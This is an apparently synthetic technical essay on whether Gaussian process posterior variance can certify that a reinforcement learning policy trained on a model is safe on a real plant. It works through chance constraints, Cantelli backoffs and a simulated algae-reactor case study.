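# Can Gaussian process posterior variance certify that a policy learned on a model is safe on the real system?

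## What does the variance of a Gaussian process measure, and what must a safety certificate state?

Reinforcement learning finds a control rule, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy takes the current state of a system and returns an action. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts the policy to increase that reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints, such as a temperature limit, and looks for the policy that earns the most reward while satisfying them.

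In high-stakes applications, a policy is usually trained on a model before it is used on the system it will control, which engineers call the plant. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give two reasons. A learner that explores on the real system must visit harmful states to learn that they are harmful, and simulated experience is often orders of magnitude faster and cheaper. For chemical processes, Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, call offline training "absolutely required" because plant data are expensive and a half-trained policy is hazardous.

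No model matches its plant exactly. The difference between how the two respond to the same state and action is called plant-model mismatch, or the sim-to-real gap. It harms a policy more than an ordinary forecast, because an optimiser exploits whatever raises the reward on the model, including the model's errors. A policy can therefore satisfy every constraint in training and violate one when first used on the plant.

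One proposed remedy is to train the policy on a model that provides uncertainty estimates, such as a Gaussian process (GP), which returns a prediction and a variance for every input. If the variance is large where the model may be wrong, the policy could stay further from its safety limits there. Whether that margin guarantees safety depends on what the variance measures and what the guarantee must state.

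### The constraint

The state of the plant at time step $t$ (for example, its concentrations, temperatures or positions) is $x_t$, and the input that the controller applies is $u_t$. A policy $\pi(u_t \mid x_t)$ assigns probabilities to inputs given the state; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one input. The plant then moves to a new state $x_{t+1}$, partly at random. A rollout is one run from an initial state to the final step $T$.

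Mowbray and colleagues write each constraint as a linear inequality, $A_j^\top x_t \le b_j$, for $j = 1, \dots, n_g$. With one temperature and one limit, it reduces to "temperature at most $b$". Random disturbances may have no upper limit, in which case no policy can rule out a violation altogether, and the requirement has to allow for a small probability $\alpha$ of failure:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\bigcap_{t=0}^{T}\;\bigcap_{j=1}^{n_g}\left\{A_j^\top x_t \le b_j\right\}\right) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

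This is a joint chance constraint. It requires at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of rollouts to satisfy all the inequalities at all time steps, which is much harder than satisfying them with the same probability at each step separately. If a policy respects its limit with probability 0.99 at each step, and violations at different steps are independent, then only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of 100-step rollouts are free of violations.

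Papers define "safe" differently. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) reviews controllers that re-plan with a learned model at every step. Its definition requires each constraint to hold at all times with its own probability $p_j$. If two constraints each hold with 95% probability, both may hold together in as few as 90% of rollouts.

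### Learning one step of the dynamics

To learn the dynamics, an engineer collects pairs $(z_i, y_i)$. The input $z_i = (x_i, u_i)$ joins a state and an action, and the output $y_i$ is one component of the state that followed. The usual assumption is

$$y_i = f(z_i) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_n^2),$$

where $f$ is the unknown function and the noise terms are independent. Mowbray and colleagues fit one GP per state component and stack the predictions. Scampicchio and colleagues also allow a physics-based model to do most of the work, in which case the GP learns only the residual, the part of the next state that the physics failed to predict.

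Rasmussen and Williams, in *Regression*, the second chapter of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), define a GP as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the values of $f$ at different inputs. Choose any ten inputs, and before seeing data the GP treats the ten function values as one draw from a ten-dimensional Gaussian. The covariances of that Gaussian come from the kernel $k(z, z')$, a function that states how strongly the values at two inputs go together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

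$$k(z,z') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal variance $s^2$ sets how far the function typically is from zero. The length scale $\ell$ is roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much. The function has nearly the same value at inputs much closer together than $\ell$, and its values at inputs many length scales apart are almost uncorrelated.

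Data enter by conditioning, that is, by keeping the functions that fit the observations and reweighting them by Bayes' rule. For Gaussians this has an exact answer. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between the training inputs and a new input $z_*$, and $y$ the vector of observed outputs. Then $f(z_*)$ has a Gaussian posterior with mean and variance

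$$\mu(z_*) = k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

$$\sigma^2(z_*) = k(z_*,z_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed outputs, with weights determined by the kernel. The variance is the prior variance, $k(z_*,z_*) = s^2$, minus a term for the information that nearby observations supply. Far from all data, $k_*$ goes to zero, so the subtracted term does too, and the standard deviation returns to $s$.

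The outputs $y$ appear in the first formula and are absent from the second.

### One observation, worked by hand

With one input dimension, signal variance 1, length scale 1, noise variance 0.01 and a single observation at input 0, the matrix $K + \sigma_n^2 I$ is the number 1.01. At input 0.5 the kernel value is $e^{-0.125} \approx 0.882$, so the variance is $1 - 0.882^2/1.01 \approx 0.229$ and the standard deviation is about 0.48. At input 2 the kernel value drops to $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, and the standard deviation is about 0.99, barely below its value of 1 before any data.

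None of this arithmetic used the observed value. The table gives the results for an observation of 1 and for an observation of 5.

| | input 0 | input 0.5 | input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| posterior mean, observed value 1 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| posterior mean, observed value 5 | 4.95 | 4.37 | 0.67 |
| posterior standard deviation, either case | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.99 |

Under this prior, an observation at input 0 has a standard deviation of about 1.005, so a value as far out as 5 has a probability of less than one in a million. An engineer who saw it would suspect that the model's scale was wrong. Conditioning on it moves the GP's mean but leaves the 0.48 unchanged. Rasmussen and Williams point out that the variance depends only on the inputs, which is a property of the Gaussian distribution. With the kernel's constants fixed, the variance measures where data were taken, using the distance the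 kernel defines. At the same inputs, plant data that show the model was badly wrong shrink the variance exactly as much as data that confirm it.

There is an indirect route by which the outputs come back. The constants $s$, $\ell$ and $\sigma_n$ are the hyperparameters, and engineers rarely know them in advance. The standard procedure picks the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density which the GP gives to the observed outputs after averaging over all functions. For $N$ observations its logarithm is

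$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\, y^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y \;-\; \tfrac12 \log\det(K+\sigma_n^2 I) \;-\; \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

The first term penalises hyperparameters that make the observed outputs surprising, and the second penalises priors that spread probability over too many possible outputs. If we fix the noise variance and the length scale in the one-observation example and fit only the signal variance, the maximum lies where $s^2 + 0.01 = y^2$. An observed value of 1 gives $s^2 = 0.99$ and leaves the standard deviation at input 0.5 at 0.48. An observed value of 5 gives $s^2 = 24.99$ and raises that standard deviation to about 2.35.

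A failed prediction therefore does affect the band, but only through $s$, a single number for the whole input space. The band widens everywhere and doesn't show where the prediction failed. With many observations, the good regions also dilute the effect of one bad region on $s$.

The same data can produce quite different fits. Rasmussen and Williams generated points from a GP with length scale 1, signal standard deviation 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1, the same settings as in the example above. They then fixed the length scale at 0.3 and fitted the other hyperparameters. The fitted noise fell to 0.00005, and the error bars grew rapidly away from the data. With the length scale fixed at 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89, and the fit was a slowly varying curve with heavy noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true values in that case. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that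 the optimisation is non-convex, so a solver may stop at a poor local optimum or give a result that depends on where it started.

*Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes the common practice of fitting the hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood, then keeping them fixed while computing error bounds. With the hyperparameters fixed, the variance again depends only on the inputs, and its formula does not account for error in their fitted values. This is one of several reasons the variance can be too small on a real plant.

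### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the plant or its measurements, which remains even with more data.

The variance $\sigma^2(z_*)$ above is the latent variance, which describes uncertainty about the noise-free function $f$. Adding the noise variance gives the predictive variance for a new noisy output, $\sigma^2(z_*) + \sigma_n^2$. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) treats the noise variance as the aleatoric part and the latent variance as the epistemic part, and current work such as *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) keeps this division.

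In the one-observation example, if the engineer repeats the measurement at input 0 many times, the latent standard deviation there approaches zero, while the noise variance remains 0.01. At input 0.5, half a length scale away, the latent standard deviation falls only from 0.48 to 0.47, because even unlimited measurements at 0 would not determine the function's value there.

The epistemic and noise parts of the variance are not completely separate. *Wiener Chaos in Kernel Regression* (2023) notes that the supposedly epistemic variance still contains the noise variance, inside the matrix inverse. In the example, raising the assumed noise variance from 0.01 to 1 raises the latent standard deviation at input 0.5 from 0.48 to 0.78, even though the data stay in the same place. A wrong noise estimate therefore distorts both parts.

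Whether a safety margin needs the latent variance or the full predictive variance depends on where the noise is. Scampicchio and colleagues assume that the sensors measure the state exactly, so all scatter in the data is process noise, which moves the plant, and the next state has the full predictive variance. If the scatter were all sensor error, the true state would not vary with it, and the latent variance would be the right one for a single step. The regression equation has one noise term for both, so it cannot be used to separate them. Mowbray and colleagues describe their posterior as expressing elements of both kinds of uncertainty, but the variance formula they print is the latent one, and they draw the next state from a Gaussian with that variance. Taken as printed, this leaves out any process noise.

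The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) criticizes many papers for showing error bars that are "completely undefined", with no indication of which uncertainty they represent. Its own GP plots show the mean plus or minus two latent standard deviations, which is a 95% credible set for the noise-free function.

Whether the epistemic part of the variance is relevant to the plant also depends on where the training data came from. Li and Lee (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control*, use a GP to predict future cost and note that its training rollouts can come from a simulator. They add that more rollouts reduce the sampling error but cannot remove the bias caused by plant-model mismatch, and that the posterior variance "does not directly quantify simulator-plant discrepancy". Their GP does not model the dynamics, but the same reasoning applies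 to one that does, because a GP's variance concerns the function that produced its training data. If that data came from a simulator, the variance can shrink to nothing even where the plant behaves differently. The variance measures uncertainty about the plant only if the GP was trained on plant data, and then only as far as its kernel, noise model and hyperparameters suit that plant.

### The elements of a certificate

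A certificate here is a statement that a given policy will satisfy its constraints on the real system, with a stated probability and under named assumptions. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) defines the basic task for a Markov decision process (MDP), a system whose next state depends only on the present state and action. The task consists of an unknown MDP that can be sampled, a policy, and a specification that the policy should meet. A method solves the task if its answer is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ once it has drawn enough samples. The number of samples required may depend on the size of the problem, but not on which problem of that size the method is given.

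Tangri and Calliess also require the statement to concern the specific policy and the specific environment, which rules out much earlier work. Some methods train against a family of simulated dynamics and have a theorem about the training procedure. That theorem applies to the assumed family, and whether the real system belongs to that family is a separate question.

A complete certificate therefore has to fix the following:

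- the policy, frozen, with these parameters and no later update of them;
- the plant, including the operating conditions under which the statement applies;
- the constraint, written out;
- the horizon, and the initial states from which a rollout may start;
- the probability with which the constraint holds;
- what that probability is taken over;
- the assumptions, in a form that somebody could check or at least dispute.

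Leaving any of these vague changes what the certificate guarantees the operator. Tangri and Calliess, for instance, call a policy safe if its expected discounted cost on the real system stays below a limit. This constraint is definite, but it limits only an average, so a policy can satisfy it while a sizeable share of its rollouts break a temperature limit, provided the other rollouts have low enough costs to compensate. Their certificate would therefore not establish a joint chance constraint. They do state their assumptions, including that costs have a known upper bound, that the policy used to collect the test data is itself safe, and that nobody trained or selected the candidate policy on those data.

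The posterior variance covers only a small part of this list. It measures uncertainty about one state component, at one input, one step ahead, and does not involve a policy, a constraint or a horizon.

### Two meanings of probability

Stating what a safety certificate's probability is taken over needs the most care, because a GP has its own probability, which differs from the one an operator would naturally have in mind.

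The GP's probability is Bayesian. The model starts with a distribution over functions, which narrows once the data are included, and "95%" means that 95% of the remaining probability lies on functions that pass through the interval. To turn this into a claim about the real function, *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) explicitly assumes that the function is a sample from a GP whose hyperparameters are drawn from a known distribution.

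In a frequentist guarantee, the plant is a fixed function and only the data are random. A 95% guarantee means that if we collected data from the same plant many times, with fresh noise each time, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value.

The one-observation example shows how much Bayesian probability and frequentist coverage can differ. At input 0.5, the interval of two standard deviations around the mean has a Bayesian probability of about 95%. Suppose first that the plant's true function equals 1 at both input 0 and input 0.5. The observation at input 0 is 1, give or take 0.1, the interval runs from about −0.08 to 1.83, and it contains the true value in practically every repetition. Now suppose that the true function equals 1 at input 0 and 2.2 at input 0.5. The interval is the same, but it does not contain 2.2. To cover 2.2, the noise would have to push the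 observation above 1.42, more than four noise standard deviations from the true value, which happens in fewer than one repetition in fifty thousand. The frequentist coverage is therefore essentially 100% for the first plant and essentially zero for the second. The 95% is an average over all the plants possible under the prior, weighted by their prior plausibility, and the second plant has little weight in that average.

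That average is meaningful for someone who runs a large fleet of reactors whose behaviour varies as the prior describes, because about 5% of the intervals will miss the true value. The owner of a single reactor has only a degree of belief, which is as reliable as the prior.

This is why control engineers tend to ask for the frequentist version. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, describe the robust approach: derive from the data a set of possible plants that contains the true one with high probability, then find a controller that works for every member of the set. The argument goes through only if the set contains this particular plant. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, name a second obstacle. The posterior variance is a pointwise measure, so a 95% interval at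 each input does not give 95% confidence that the function stays inside the band at all inputs, and a policy may visit many of them. What the frequentist setting calls for is a scaling factor $\beta$ such that

$$\mathbb{P}\left(|f(z)-\mu(z)| \le \beta\,\sigma(z)\ \text{ for all } z\right) \ge 1-\delta,$$

with the probability taken over the data and $f$ held fixed. Theorems that supply such a $\beta$ exist, at the price of an assumption about how complex $f$ is.

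*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters* offers a practical argument for the Bayesian approach: a prior over hyperparameters gives a straightforward way to narrow down the candidates from data, whereas no such way is evident in the frequentist setting. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe acknowledge that their frequentist bounds assume a given, correct kernel and do not directly apply once the engineer has fitted the hyperparameters. The two approaches can't be combined to fill this gap, because they make different assumptions about $f$. The frequentist theorems typically assume that $f$ belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. As Scampicchio and colleagues recall, functions drawn from the GP with that kernel generally fall outside this space with probability one, so they violate the frequentist assumption even though both analyses use the same $\mu$ and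 $\sigma$.

A whole rollout adds another layer of uncertainty, because the plant itself is random from run to run. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) keeps the layers separate by using two numbers: an upper bound on the probability that a trajectory violates the constraints, and the confidence that this bound holds. Simulated rollouts on a GP tend to merge the layers. Suppose that 5% of such rollouts violate a constraint. This could happen because disturbances cause a violation in one run out of twenty under every plausible function, or because every run ends in a violation under 5% of the plausible functions and none does under the rest. The plant is only one of these functions, so in the first case its operator should expect a violation in about one run out of twenty, while in the second every run will violate a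 constraint or none will.

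## How is the variance turned into a safety margin for a learned policy?

A safety method can use the posterior variance in three ways. It can tighten the constraints by keeping the predicted state further from each limit as the standard deviation grows. It can subtract a penalty from the reward where the variance is high, so that the policy learns to stay where the model had data. Or it can block policies and actions that look too risky. MOReL, a 2020 method, does this by putting a penalty of minus infinity on any transition into unknown states, according to *UNIQ* (2026).

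*Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* (Bradford, Imsland and colleagues, 2019) combined tightening and the variance penalty for controllers that re-plan at every step. In 2021 Mowbray and colleagues combined them for learned policies. Their method first fits GPs to plant data and uses the variance to calculate how far the state should stay from each limit. The reward includes that distance and the variance itself, and a learning algorithm trains a policy on rollouts of the GPs. A search over scale factors then adjusts the distance until enough of those rollouts satisfy the constraints.

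### One GP per state component

Mowbray and colleagues give each component's GP a Matérn 5/2 kernel, which allows rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel. They stack the separate predictions into a mean vector and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ with the individual variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The zeros amount to assuming that the one-step errors of different components are independent, which is rarely true in a bioreactor. If the cells grow faster than the model predicts, biomass ends up higher than predicted and nitrate, which the cells consume, ends up lower. This correlation matters when a constraint involves more than one component, such as a limit on the ratio of product to biomass. Suppose a constraint limits the difference between two components, each with a standard deviation of 1. The diagonal matrix gives the difference a standard deviation of 1.41.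 If the errors have a correlation of −0.8, the correct figure is 1.90.

### Dividing the allowed risk

The joint chance constraint, with its allowed failure probability $\alpha$, has no convenient formula, so it is replaced with separate constraints. Boole's inequality states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their individual probabilities. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) gives the resulting rule, which is to assign each constraint its own allowed failure probability so that these add up to no more than $\alpha$.

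Mowbray and colleagues divide the risk equally. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and three constraints, each receives $\alpha_j = 0.001/3 \approx 0.00033$. (They print the condition on the sum with the inequality reversed, but the equal split satisfies the correct version.)

This division doesn't account for the number of time steps. A rollout fails if it violates a constraint at any step, so the relevant event for constraint $j$ is a violation at one or more steps. The derivation instead defines the event as a violation at every step, which is far rarer, and then applies the whole share of 0.00033 to each step separately. The test process has six steps after the initial state, which gives 18 combinations of constraint and step. Boole's inequality then guarantees a joint violation probability of at most $18 \times 0.00033 = 0.006$, six times the intended 0.001.

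The gap probably comes from the work that the derivation follows. Paulson, Buehler and colleagues (2015), in *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints*, require all constraints to hold together with a given probability at each predicted step, and place no requirement on the whole horizon. For that weaker condition, dividing the risk among the constraints is enough. A condition on whole rollouts needs a share of the risk for each constraint at each time step, as in *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems* (2023). Here each share would be $0.001/18 \approx 0.000056$.

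### From a variance to a backoff

The next step turns each small probability into a distance. Take one constraint, such as "temperature at most $b$", at one time step. The temperature $Z$ varies between rollouts around its mean. The Cantelli-Chebyshev inequality limits how often it can exceed that mean by a distance $\Delta$ or more:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z] \ge \Delta\right) \le \frac{\operatorname{Var}[Z]}{\operatorname{Var}[Z] + \Delta^2}.$$

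Setting the right-hand side equal to the allowed risk $\alpha_j$ and solving for $\Delta$ gives the backoff. For a general linear constraint it is

$$\Delta_{j,t} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_j}{\alpha_j}}\;\sqrt{A_j^\top \Sigma\, A_j},$$

where the second root is the standard deviation of the constrained quantity. If the mean state satisfies the tightened constraint $A_j^\top \bar{x}_t + \Delta_{j,t} \le b_j$, the actual state breaks the original limit with probability at most $\alpha_j$.

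With $\alpha_j = 0.00033$, the first root is $\sqrt{2999}$, or about 55, so the mean must stay about 55 standard deviations from the limit. If the error were Gaussian, 3.4 standard deviations would be enough. For a reactor with a limit of 100°C and a standard deviation of 0.5°C, the Cantelli backoff keeps the mean temperature below about 73°C, and the Gaussian backoff keeps it below 98.3°C. Counting all 18 combinations of constraint and step would raise the multipliers from 55 and 3.4 to 134 and 3.9.

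The factor is so large because the inequality holds for every distribution with the given mean and variance. Equality occurs when one rollout in 3,000 is 55 standard deviations above the mean and all the others share a single value about 0.02 standard deviations below it, but no reactor behaves like this. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems* uses the one-sided Vysochanskij-Petunin inequality, which makes the mild assumption that the distribution has a single peak and would reduce the factor from 55 to about 37.

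The inequality depends on the GP's mean and variance both being right, and it includes no correction for a biased mean or a variance that is too small.

### Whose variance is it?

Cantelli's inequality requires the variance of the state at time $t$ across all possible rollouts, which includes deviations built up over earlier steps. Mowbray and colleagues instead use the GP's posterior variance for a single step, which is calculated as if the preceding state and action were known exactly.

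How much this matters depends on the dynamics. Suppose every step adds an independent temperature error with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. After six steps, the standard deviation is 1.2°C if earlier errors persist unchanged, and 2.1°C if the process amplifies each existing deviation by 20% per step. If the controller halves each existing deviation at every step, the standard deviation stays below 0.6°C, close to the one-step figure. Paulson and colleagues calculate the accumulated covariance, including the effect of control inputs that respond to past disturbances. They can do so exactly because their system is linear and they assume that its matrices and the covariance of its disturbances are known, but no exact formula exists for a nonlinear GP.

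The one-step variance is justified if the policy, from every state it reaches, chooses an action that keeps the mean of the next state at least a full backoff from every limit. The probability of a violation at the next step is then small whatever happened before. However, the training procedure does not enforce this condition. The multiplier of 55 is also needlessly large for a single step, because the GP's one-step distribution is Gaussian and the multiplier should be about 3.4, or 3.9 with time steps included. A consistent derivation would pair the accumulated variance with Cantelli's factor, or the one-step variance with the Gaussian factor, but the published formula pairs the one-step variance with Cantelli's factor.

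### The reward

Reinforcement learning maximises a reward and has no built-in way of handling constraints, so the tightened limits have to enter as penalties. At each step the policy receives

$$R_{t+1} \;-\; \operatorname{tr}\left(\zeta\,\Sigma(z_t)\right) \;-\; \kappa\,\left\lVert \max\left(0,\; A^\top x_{t+1} + \Delta_t - b\right)\right\rVert_p ,$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the ordinary process reward, such as the amount of product. The last term is zero while the sampled next state respects all the tightened limits and grows with the size of any breach. The norm $p$ is 1 or 2, which determines how breaches of several limits combine.

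The middle term is the variance penalty. The diagonal matrix $\zeta$ divides each component's posterior variance by the variance of that component in the training data and multiplies the result by 300. If the posterior standard deviation of all three components is 1% of their spread in the data, the penalty is 0.09 per step. At 10% it is 9 per step, which is large compared with the total reward of about 15 for an entire batch. The penalty therefore strongly favors policies that stay near the data. Since the variance reflects only where the data lie, the penalty cannot keep the policy out of a region that the data cover but the model describes badly.

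Mowbray and colleagues note that the two penalties overlap. The backoff also grows with the variance, so an uncertain state near a limit is penalized twice, which may make the policy overcautious.

A more serious limitation is that a penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. The constraint weight is $\kappa = 34$. If 1% of rollouts exceed a tightened limit by 0.1 at one step, the average reward falls by $34 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.034$, and training will still favour the behaviour that causes this whenever it adds more than 0.034 to the average reward elsewhere. A rollout can exceed a tightened limit without exceeding the real one, but whether the real limits hold still has to be checked after training.

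### Training on rollouts of the GPs

The policy is a recurrent neural network, which retains information about earlier steps of the batch. In each training rollout, the program draws an initial state, then repeatedly uses the policy to choose an input and samples the next state from the GP posterior until the batch ends. It adds each sampled state to the GP's data for the rest of that rollout, so that the rollout follows a single possible plant. The program updates the policy after every 200 rollouts.

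Mowbray and colleagues update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A second network estimates the expected reward from each state. PPO makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than this estimate, and less probable otherwise. The rollouts came from the old policy and may provide little information about a very different one, so moving an action's probability more than 20% from its old value brings no further gain in PPO's objective.

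The safety argument does not depend on PPO, because all the safety terms are in the reward, which any other reinforcement learning algorithm could maximise. For evaluation, Mowbray and colleagues drop the random exploration and always apply the policy's most probable input.

### Shrinking the backoff

A margin of 55 standard deviations would often leave the policy almost no room to operate. Bradford and colleagues call tightening based on Chebyshev's inequality "often excessively conservative", and Mowbray and colleagues agree that it leads to policies that run far from the limits. They therefore multiply each constraint's backoff by a factor $\xi_j$ between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 keeps the margin at 55 standard deviations, about 0.06 reduces it to the Gaussian value of 3.4, and 0 removes it.

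With any factor below 1, the formula no longer provides the guarantee it was derived from. At 3.4 standard deviations, Cantelli's inequality only limits the violation probability to 8% for each constraint at each step. Summed over 18 combinations of constraint and step, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The margin should still be proportional to the standard deviation, but the multiplier has to be chosen another way.

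To test a set of multipliers, the program trains a policy, runs it on the GPs many times and counts the rollouts that satisfy all constraints at every step. Because the count reflects deviations that accumulate over a whole rollout, it makes up for not dividing the allowed violation probability across time steps and for using a variance that covers only one step. The evidence for safety therefore comes from this count rather than from the inequality.

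Each set of multipliers requires training a new policy, so trying thousands is impractical. Mowbray and colleagues use Bayesian optimization, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate. It fits a separate GP to the scores of the multipliers tried so far, then tries those with the largest expected improvement. Each training run starts from a policy already trained without constraints, which saves time.

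### What the search rewards

The score of a set of multipliers combines performance and safety. Apart from a change of sign, it is

$$\left(J - 0.1\,\sigma_J\right)\,\exp\left(-c\,\left(F_{LB} - (1-\alpha)\right)^2\right),$$

where $J$ is the average process reward, $\sigma_J$ its standard deviation over rollouts, and $F_{LB}$ a lower confidence bound on the probability that a rollout satisfies all constraints. The exponential equals 1 when that bound is exactly on target and falls on either side.

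With the published setting $c = 1$, the exponential falls very slowly. Suppose one policy meets the target of 99.9%, and another has a bound of only 86% but a process reward 2% higher, after the small deduction for variability. The exponential for the second policy is about 0.981, and $1.02 \times 0.981$ is slightly more than 1, so the second policy scores higher. Mowbray and colleagues say that a larger $c$ would give more weight to the constraints but could make the search harder. The policy they finally selected had no violations in 500 GP rollouts, though the score did not require this.

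Because the number of rollouts is finite, the observed share of safe ones can be too high by chance. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method for proportions, accounts for this by giving a lower bound on the true share. After 500 rollouts without a violation, the lower bound at 99% confidence is 0.991, below the target of 0.999. Reaching 0.999 takes about 4,600 rollouts without a violation.

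Bradford and colleagues state the correct formula in their theorem, but the algorithm later in the paper gives a different one, which also appears in Mowbray and colleagues. That formula uses the wrong end of the distribution and would return 0.99998 for the same 500 rollouts. This may be only a printing error, since the bounds that Mowbray and colleagues report for their benchmark controllers lie below the observed shares, as they should. Selecting a policy can also make the bound too optimistic, because the interval is valid for one policy fixed in advance, and a search that keeps the best of many candidates tends to favour lucky counts. A fresh set of rollouts for the selected policy would remove that bias.

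### A probability under the model

The count is based on rollouts of the GPs, not on runs of the real plant. The tuned multipliers make the policy satisfy its constraints with the desired probability if the plant behaves like a random draw from the GP posterior. Bradford and colleagues include this condition in their guarantee, which assumes the GP to be "a correct description of the uncertainty of the system". More rollouts make the estimated probability under the model more precise, but they do not show whether the condition holds.

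Tuning also removes protection against errors in the GP. The full Cantelli backoff is larger than an accurate GP would need, but part of the excess covers such errors. Suppose that the GP's standard deviation is three times too small and the real errors are Gaussian. The original backoff of 55 model standard deviations is still 18 real ones, which is ample. If tuning has shrunk it to 3.4, the real margin is only 1.1 standard deviations, and a state held at that distance breaks the limit about 13% of the time. The count of safe GP rollouts is the same in both cases.

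### Backoffs from sampled rollouts

In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, the direct predecessor of the 2021 method, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) compute the backoffs from simulations instead of a formula. They first train a policy with no margin and simulate it many times. For each constraint and time step, they set the initial backoff to the distance between the constrained quantity's mean and a high quantile. If the mean temperature at step 5 is 96°C and 99% of rollouts stay below 99°C, the backoff for that step is 3°C. They then scale the backoffs with one multiplier per constraint. They choose the multipliers by Bayesian optimization, as in the 2021 method, but score each candidate only by how close its lower bound comes to the target.

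This measures the accumulated spread directly and needs no assumption about its shape, so it avoids both Cantelli's large factor and the confusion over variances. However, the initial spread is measured under the policy without a margin. A cautious policy may visit other states, where the uncertainty is different, but the multiplier can only rescale the backoffs, not change their profile across steps. In the 2021 method the backoff changes with the state and action, so a policy can get a smaller margin by moving to a better-known region. Mowbray and colleagues' formula sets the initial backoffs without sampling, but tuning the multipliers still requires it, so the efficiency they claim applies only to the initial backoffs.

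In the 2020 simulations, backoffs raised constraint satisfaction but lowered the final product concentration. In one case, the equations of a bioreactor were known but some parameters were uncertain. Backoffs raised the share of 1,000 simulated rollouts that satisfied all constraints from 51% to 100%, against a target of 99%, while the concentration fell from 0.167 to 0.163. In another case, the learner had only a GP trained on eight simulated batches. The share rose from 24% to 97%, against a target of 95%, and the concentration fell from 0.171 to 0.153. The policies without backoffs were trained with the same constraint penalty, so penalizing violations of the original limits was not enough to meet either target.

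### Penalties from model ensembles

Some methods in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed dataset, use a penalty closely related to the variance penalty. The best-known example is *MOPO* (2020), which trains several neural networks to predict the next state and subtracts a multiple of their uncertainty from the reward. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this uncertainty is typically the disagreement between the networks, which make similar predictions where data are plentiful and tend to diverge elsewhere.

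According to *NeoRL* (2021), the original default penalty was the largest standard deviation that any single network predicts, which in theory measures the noise in the system. Disagreement between the networks was an alternative. In the 2020 experiments, both penalties did much better than no penalty. They performed about equally on standard benchmarks, and the predicted standard deviation did better on tasks that required going beyond the data. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites later work that reported better results using cautious estimates of future reward instead of model uncertainty.

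Ensembles and GPs can fail in different ways. The disagreement between an ensemble's trained networks depends on the observed outputs as well as the inputs, so surprising outputs can affect it locally. But networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. A GP's variance is sure to grow away from the data, but its size depends on the kernel and hyperparameters. Mowbray and colleagues prefer GPs because they work with small datasets and express uncertainty without a separate approximation.

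The ensemble methods also aim at a different guarantee. In *MOPO*, the penalty is meant to make the reward on the model a lower bound on the reward in the real system. This requires the uncertainty estimate to be at least as large as the model's true error. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that the estimate is a heuristic in practice. Even if the bound held, it would concern only average reward, so it would not establish a joint chance constraint.

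## What did the test on a simulated algae reactor show?

In 2021 Mowbray and colleagues tested their method on a simulated fed-batch fermentation, in which microalgae make the pigment lutein while the operator keeps adding nutrient. They trained a policy on GPs and then ran it on what they call the "real uncertain process", which was the same set of differential equations that had produced the GPs' training data.

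### The process and its limits

The state has three components, the concentrations of biomass $c_X$, nitrate $c_N$ and lutein $c_L$. They change according to

$$\dot c_X = r_X\,\frac{c_N}{c_N+K_N}\,c_X - d_X\,c_X,$$

$$\dot c_N = -Y\,r_X\,\frac{c_N}{c_N+K_N}\,c_X + F,$$

$$\dot c_L = r_L\,\frac{c_N}{c_N+K_L}\,c_X - d_L\,c_L\,c_X .$$

The algae grow at a rate $r_X$ and make lutein at a rate $r_L$, both of which depend on the light. The fractions describe how both processes slow as nitrate runs out. Growth uses up nitrate in proportion to $Y$, and the inflow $F$ replaces it. The terms with $d_X$ and $d_L$ describe the decay of biomass and the consumption of lutein.

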